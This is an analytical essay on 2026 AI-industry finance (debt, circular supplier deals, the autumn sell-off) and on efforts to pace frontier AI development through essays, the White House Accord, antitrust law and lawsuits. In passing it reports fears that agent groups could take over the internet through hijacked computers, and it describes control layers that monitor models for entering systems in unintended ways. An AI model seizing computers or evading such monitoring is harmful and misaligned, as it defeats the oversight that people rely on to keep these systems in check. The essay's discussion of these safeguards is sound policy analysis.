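Until 2026, the largest companies could pay for most of this spending from their own profits. Borrowing has since grown quickly. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

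The four companies spent about $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, less than the $680 billion. But these figures don't show what share of that spending comes from debt, because many of the borrowers are other companies, such as small data-centre operators.

Recorded debt also understates what companies have promised to pay. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Fed put the debt of seven large technology companies at just over $800 billion. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed also found $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that seven companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets. This is not quite the same as owing $3 trillion, because a company can sometimes renegotiate a lease or pass it on to someone else.

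### Suppliers that pay their customers

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, and the customer buys the supplier's products. In September 2025, for example, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to filling new data centres with Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025).

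The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has tried to measure how common this is. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis, describes the BIS study of 1,246 AI companies. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the investment in these companies came from other AI companies. Of that money, 46.4% went to a company with which the investor also had a supply relationship. These figures imply that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies was circular. Circular deals made up only 16.1% of the number of deals between AI companies, so they tend to be larger than the others.

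Lee traces one chain through SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that is one of OpenAI's main backers:

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers | SoftBank | Loans, September 2026 |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $10 billion for shares, 1 October |
| OpenAI | SoftBank's energy affiliate | Rent for a data centre in Ohio |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Payment for chips |
| Nvidia | The Ohio project | Guarantee of up to $105 billion on OpenAI's behalf |

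Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and is the Ohio site's only chip supplier. Its stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January to $93.9 billion in July. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of these deals, puts the July figure at $99 billion. Francis also warns that announcements can greatly exceed contracts. News reports in July described $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI, but the guarantee the two companies signed in August was for $105 billion.

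Guaranteeing a developer's rent can be riskier for a supplier than buying the developer's shares. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 million of shares in a developer, which spends all the money on chips that cost $4 million to make. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses only the $4 million. If it had guaranteed $10 million of the developer's rent, it could lose all $10 million, because the rent goes to somebody else.

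Circular deals can be sound. Car makers lend to car buyers, and a chip maker may know better than a bank which developers have good prospects. The BIS study compares circular deals with those of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent phone companies the money to buy their equipment. Such sales are poor evidence of demand, because some of the customer's money came from the seller.

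### How one company's trouble could reach the others

Suppose two developers each pay a cloud company 10 a year for computing power. The cloud company spends 5 on running costs and 12 on repaying loans secured on its chips, which leaves 3. If one developer loses customers and halves its payments, the cloud company is 2 short.

A cloud company that cannot pay its debts will probably cancel its next chip order, which hurts the chip maker. If it still cannot pay, its lenders may seize its chips and sell them. That lowers the price of used chips, including those that secure loans to other cloud companies. Lenders may then charge those companies more or refuse to renew their loans, so an AI developer that rents from them could pay more for computing power even if its own business is healthy.

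In a downturn, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in customers would lose value, and it might have to pay on its guarantees, all at the same time. The Fed notes that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge as security. They are most likely to have to pay on these guarantees when chips are hard to sell. The $105 billion guarantee is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July. That sum looks manageable in a good year but would be harder to pay in a downturn.

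Banks also link AI companies to one another. EconoTimes reports that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, power companies and others involved in this financing. A bank that loses money on one data centre may lend less to other data-centre projects.

Trouble at one AI developer can spread quickly to others through share prices, because an investor who lowers their valuation of one developer has a reason to reconsider the rest. SoftBank's shares fell when reports in June suggested that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

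A developer's failure could also help its rivals, who might gain its customers and rent its computing power cheaply. Rivals are more likely to gain if the developer failed through its own mistakes, and more likely to suffer if it failed because demand for AI was lower than expected.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its 6 October record, and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Democrats had just won the US midterm elections, and investors feared limits on new data centres.

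Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also describes other causes: higher interest rates since late summer, tighter financing, and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028.

Shares in the companies that depended most on borrowing and new construction fell the most. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia was down 9%, its competitor AMD 15%, and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius 12% and 15%. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft, which have large profits from other businesses, were down only 2–2.5%. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

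The slide continued on 25 November, when the Nasdaq 100, which covers the Nasdaq's largest companies, fell more than 4%, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia was down more than 7% at midday, and EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) again attributed the fall to doubts about revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 after that day's fall, only about 0.5% below its close on 5 November.

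Contagion occurs when trouble at one company spreads to others through the links between them, while a common shock occurs when the same news affects them all. The reported causes of the sell-off, especially the election and interest rates, suggest a common shock. The uneven losses do not rule this out. On 5 November, for example, CoreWeave was down about twice as much as the Nasdaq 100. If its shares normally move twice as far as the index, the common shock explains the whole fall.

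The pattern also differs from the hedge fund losses of August 2007, when prices recovered within days once the forced selling stopped. A month after 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite had not recovered. This suggests investors had changed their minds about what AI companies were worth. Some forced selling may have added to the fall, because the Fed reported that hedge fund borrowing was at its highest since its data began in 2013.

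CoreWeave's rising insurance cost is a sign of strain that could lead to contagion, but the news reports do not describe a default at one company that brought down others. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November is a better test. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 10%, according to *The AI money loop* (Belshaw, 2026). Because this news was about one company, an unusually large drop that day in the shares of companies that rely on Nvidia's money would be evidence of contagion. Belshaw points out that new managers might reconsider Nvidia's commitments to those companies.

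### What central banks and the IMF have said

In 2025, officials worried mostly about share prices. The Bank of England warned in October that AI companies' valuations looked stretched and that a sharp correction had become more likely, according to SiliconANGLE's *New reports add to concerns about potential AI bubble* (2025). The same month, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared valuations to those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. But the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that a crash would be less likely to damage the financial system because companies were not funding the boom with debt. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

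The growth of borrowing in 2026 has weakened Gourinchas's reassurance, and officials now worry more about credit. In June the BIS warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as much as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS also considered the terms of many circular deals poorly disclosed and saw a risk that companies had pledged the same asset to several lenders. In December 2025, a German banking supervisor had already told a conference that outsiders could hardly see the ties between AI companies (PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*).

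In September 2026 the Bank of England warned that circular financing could increase losses. The Fed reached a similar conclusion in its November report and added that data-centre investment might soon grow faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s, though it still described the banking system as sound. The market participants and other contacts it surveyed mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but expected cyberattacks and government debt problems to do the most damage.

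None of these warnings gives a probability. They concern losses to investors and the economy, not dangerous AI systems.

### Would a government rescue a large AI company?

The dispute began in earnest in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee could help pay for chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed.

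Sacks's argument is convincing if one developer fails alone, but much weaker if several run out of money together, which is the case that matters for collective moral hazard. A government might then worry about losing the country's lead over China, or about the banks. It could also help without rescuing any developer, for example by protecting lenders or buying computing power. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, which shows that it will invest in a struggling technology company it considers strategically important.

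The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt has reached a record, which is some evidence that lenders are not confident of a government rescue. However, CoreWeave is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and lenders might expect the government to treat it differently. The hope of winning the race may also be enough to explain why developers spend so much, even if they don't expect a rescue.

### Whether the financing strengthens the race

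Long-term contracts make a slowdown more expensive. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, and delaying a model would cut its revenue by 20%. If it could also cut its costs by 20%, its profit would fall only from 10 to 8. If contracts fixed all its costs, it would make a loss of 10.

Anthropic's commitments show how large this pressure could be. The company filed for a stock market listing, or IPO, in September, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports. According to Francis, an amended filing lists $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power. About half is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $108 billion a year. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year, so its revenue must grow by almost 60% to cover these payments alone. Revenue has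 been growing much faster than that, from nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but a long pause could put the payments at risk.

A developer owes its fixed costs whether it moves quickly or slowly, so they give it a reason to move quickly only if the slower plan might leave it short of cash. It can also use computing power it has already paid for to do safety research. The pressure to move quickly is therefore strongest on companies that must keep raising money.

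Investors' expectations add to the competitive pressure. In November, investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at $1.2–1.3 trillion, about 18 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. Few would pay that without expecting rapid growth. A stock market listing would let investors respond to a delayed model by selling shares on any trading day, although it would also require the company to disclose more, including the commitments described above. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

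OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 suggests that a developer can resist such pressure. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be a bad time to list, given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

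But Stan points out that the 2027 date was months old by then, and that the delay had earlier been attributed to OpenAI's readiness and its hope for a $1 trillion valuation. Ma reports that another consideration in June was the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. The safety explanation may still be sincere, but a delay that also suited OpenAI commercially is weak evidence that it would put safety ahead of money, and postponing a listing does not itself slow AI development. OpenAI also still needs private investors, and by November it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, less than it had sought.

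Anthropic, by contrast, was going ahead with its listing, planned for 19 November (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*), despite rising financing costs and fears of a bubble (Condon, 2026, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*). By mid-November it was the only company left on what had been a busy autumn calendar of technology listings (KSL, 2026, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*). Yet Anthropic also called for slower AI development while preparing to list, and it paused the general release of new advanced models within weeks of the planned date. If listing plans do create pressure to race, that pressure was not strong enough to prevent either step.

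## The attempt at a joint slowdown in 2026

During 2026 the heads of most leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, said publicly that they wanted slower development. This provides a rare test of the race models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, voluntary promises fail because each developer gains by speeding up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals can keep to a slower pace if each expects the others to do so and would soon notice if they did not.

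### The employees' statement

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company gave few details, but it thought a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could prove they were complying.

A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They wrote that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

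Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, and Gao and the other signatories have inside knowledge of the companies. But employees who felt no competitive pressure would have had little reason to sign, so the signatories' views may not be typical.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a case in which firms race only because each expects the other to. Such firms might stop once they knew they wanted the same thing. However, the signatories asked only for the option to slow down, and signing did not commit any company to use it.

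### Amodei's first essay

Much of the alarm in September was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which can then do the same. OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, and its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

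On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident. Within 6–12 months, he thought, a similar group of agents with greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

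| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors check safety practices and report incidents | Each company, starting with Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify them | The United States, its allies and China |

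Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two spent studying more capable models could now greatly reduce the risk.

Starting with evaluators makes sense because they would make it harder to break a later pacing agreement unnoticed, and because Anthropic could admit them without waiting for anyone else.

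### Agreement within nine hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly Amodei's rivals responded to his essay. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

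The executives may have replied so quickly for reasons other than copying one another. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said three days later that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The companies had also all seen the same incidents and faced the same political threat. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

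Agreeing also committed the executives to very little. In the replies that Berkowitz quotes, none of them named a speed, a date or a capability at which to stop. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment made similarly generous pledges when nobody knew where the danger point was, and then gave about half of what they had promised.

Altman made one specific promise, that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

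### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it enters computer systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

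The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually be sensible, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

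The Accord omits the most demanding part of Amodei's proposal, a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. This may be why all six companies could sign, since none had to let another get ahead. The controls might still make each developer's own failures less likely, even if they do not slow the race in Gan's model. They also allow weak oversight, because an outside auditor who visits once a year would see much less than an embedded evaluator.

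Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who was by then again described as a Trump AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI announced new products designed to make AI more independent.

### Two ideas about what to limit

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for a law based on five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

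| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and training |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders at every frontier developer |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, initially 60–90 days, before a much more capable model can help improve later ones |
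| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |

The wait is aimed at the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a company immediately puts each new model to work on its successor. It would also give people time to study the new model before it starts that work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. In *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Reece, a software developer, writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it gets.

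A wait is easier to check, because evaluators can count days more reliably than they can compare a machine's intelligence with a person's. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest this matters, since cooperation broke down when players did not know where the limit was. But someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

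The companies had been discussing such limits for some time. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had considered. It also warned that getting every developer to agree would be hard. At the end of November, the two leading companies were still proposing different kinds of limit.

### What the companies changed

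Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI had arrangements by mid-November that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

Anthropic also announced several changes with the second essay, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately.
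- It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models generally until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.

Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He said the training delay was mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and that no particular security incident had caused it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI also paused training in 2026 and has begun to publish how well its models predict text. Rivals can use these figures to follow its progress, which could make a pacing agreement easier to monitor.

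Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the measures would delay AI itself, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

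| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. The waits have more effect than the training delay because they apply to one model after another.

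Suppose a developer trains a new frontier model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model for capability work about 77% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be one generation behind.

These are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of something that has never happened. Lifland also assumes that each wait would apply to every small improvement, which companies might not accept. Even so, delaying a single training run seems unlikely to slow progress much while everything else continues.

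Other critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. He later revised the 50 to "more like 85" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price a week earlier, rose about 8% in early trading that day. By contrast, AI shares fell after the September calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Investors may have reacted differently because a general slowdown would reduce sales and demand for chips, whereas a short delay at one company might not. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will tolerate small amounts of restraint.

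### New models and faster research

Two months after the executives agreed in September to pace frontier development, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released Hydrogen and Neon. The companies had probably begun much of the work on these models before the agreement, so the releases are weak evidence that the promises were empty. The time each company takes to produce its next generation is a better test. Of the three, only Anthropic has announced a delay to a specific training run that outsiders could use to judge whether it is slowing down.

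Research is also speeding up. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can only partly check the estimate.

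Later in November, METR analysed OpenAI's published records of how well its models predict text and calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The head of Google DeepMind has also attributed faster Gemini releases partly to recursive self-improvement, according to the Chinese news report *AI巨头同日表态* (ifeng, 2026).

A short delay achieves little against acceleration on this scale. A company that now makes two years' worth of progress in each calendar year would still make about 1.8 years' worth if it stopped all research for six weeks every year. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its earlier pace.

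Much of the acceleration happened before September, so it is not evidence that the companies broke their promises. But it makes those promises harder to keep, because a developer that waits six weeks now falls further behind than it would have a year earlier.

So far, events fit Gan's model better than the more hopeful one. In Gan's model, one company's small slowdown barely affects its rivals, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's wait by proposing a different kind of limit. But in the more hopeful model, pacing is possible only once companies can monitor one another, and embedded evaluators have barely begun their work. A few months of racing before then would be consistent with both models.

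### When slowing down together is illegal

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' problem as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. The obvious solution is an agreement, but US antitrust law may forbid one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and rivals may slow down at the same time if they have not agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because companies often act alike for independent reasons.

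Judges therefore face much the same difficulty as researchers trying to distinguish copying from a response to common news. They look for signs of agreement, such as behaviour that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Slowing down in a race is such behaviour, so the July signatories' account of competitive pressure could help someone prove that the companies had colluded.

A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected it because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and judges could not excuse an agreement on the ground that "competition itself is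 unreasonable".

The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for pacing AI. Race models imply that competition makes developers careless, but under this precedent companies cannot use that claim to justify an agreement not to compete. A narrower agreement, such as a common safety test, would be easier to defend if the companies could show that it helped customers compare products or had little effect on competition.

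Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to hold back technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A broad antitrust exemption for AI companies could let them agree to hold back safety improvements that customers wanted.

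| What developers do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected, because people may petition the government together |
| Several agree on common safety tests | Often lawful, if the tests do not unfairly exclude rivals |
| Several agree on how fast to improve their models | Risky, even with a sincere safety reason |
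| All obey a speed limit set by federal law | Lawful, because the government has imposed it |

Existing law offers partial protection from antitrust claims. Companies can register joint research projects under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages to actual losses. But the law generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, which a pacing agreement would probably do. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop a customer from suing.

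The Defense Production Act may suit a joint slowdown better. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for a slowdown, the government would have to decide that slowing AI served national defence, which seems unlikely while the White House is praising the companies for pressing ahead.

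The White House Accord probably offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their efforts to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a class action in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages.

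The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed the companies' discussions. The plaintiffs take this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

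Altman's remark can be read more innocently. According to ABC News, he said that OpenAI could address AI safety alone and did not need an exemption first. Lehane's statement is harder to explain this way, but working together on safety does not necessarily mean agreeing on speed. No court had ruled on these questions when Stan described the case on 20 September, two days after the plaintiffs filed it.

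The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that the agreement harmed them, which they must do to win damages. They would have to show, for example, that it left them with worse models for the same price. The November releases and METR's estimates, which make critics doubt the companies' promises, would also help the companies argue that no slowdown had taken place.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a suit with the opposite aim. According to Claims Journal, they asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit is based on California's laws against unfair business practices.

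Both groups of plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders. The consumers treat the executives' support for pacing as evidence of collusion, while the nonprofits treat their warnings as evidence that they are knowingly building something dangerous. A company could weaken the consumers' case by showing that it did not slow down, but that would not help it against the nonprofits.

If the nonprofits won, a court order would solve the coordination problem for the five defendants, because none would fall behind the others by obeying and they would not need an agreement. However, the order would not bind Chinese developers, and a judge may be reluctant to stop an industry under a general law about unfair business practices.

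### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics suspect the companies want to protect their market position. On the night Amodei published his first essay, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself.

Chinese analysts make a similar argument in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-run Global Times. They argue that established companies can afford mandatory tests and audits, while smaller rivals would struggle. The newspaper also points out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record share sale, and that the company kept buying computing power. Global Times has its own reasons to say this, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, but the timing and the purchases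 are facts.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company had already adopted the kinds of testing it wanted the government to impose on others. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they hinder it.

In his second essay, Amodei answers some of these criticisms. His rules would not burden most small competitors, because they would exempt companies that are not near the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

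A wait before using new models would probably set back the leading company most. A developer gains little from a two-month-old model if a rival has something better, but the leader loses two months' use of the industry's best research tool. If Anthropic expects to stay ahead, its support for a 60–90 day wait is hard to explain as an attempt to keep its lead.

Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge by slowing down before any law required it, but its sacrifices have been small so far. If Lifland is right about the six-week delay, a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

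A rule that helps the market leader can also make everyone safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry with fewer firms spends more on safety, so keeping out new competitors could reduce the risk even if the motive was profit. The public would then need some other protection against high prices and concentrated power.

### Whether slowing down helps China

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that Chinese developers would catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do alone. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6–12 months.

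Developers who are ahead can sustain a moderate slowdown for longer than it might seem before losing their lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and their Chinese competitors continue at full speed.

| American speed | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| Complete halt | 9 months |
| Half speed | 18 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 3 years |

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn from American models, for example by training on their outputs, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

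Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that Amodei recommends. However, export controls could make it harder to reach an agreement with China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is far behind may race while the leader pauses, because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's first essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

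Lifland thinks even a longer lead would not be enough, because he expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years. The United States would therefore need China's cooperation. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

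Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. The American lead might cover much of that time if it is a year or two, but no plausible lead would cover ten years.

An agreement could start with something easier than a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei thinks governments could most readily ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, and then perhaps agree to test models before release. The United States and China have already arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps would not slow development, but they would give the two governments some practice in checking each other's promises.

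### Who should set the pace

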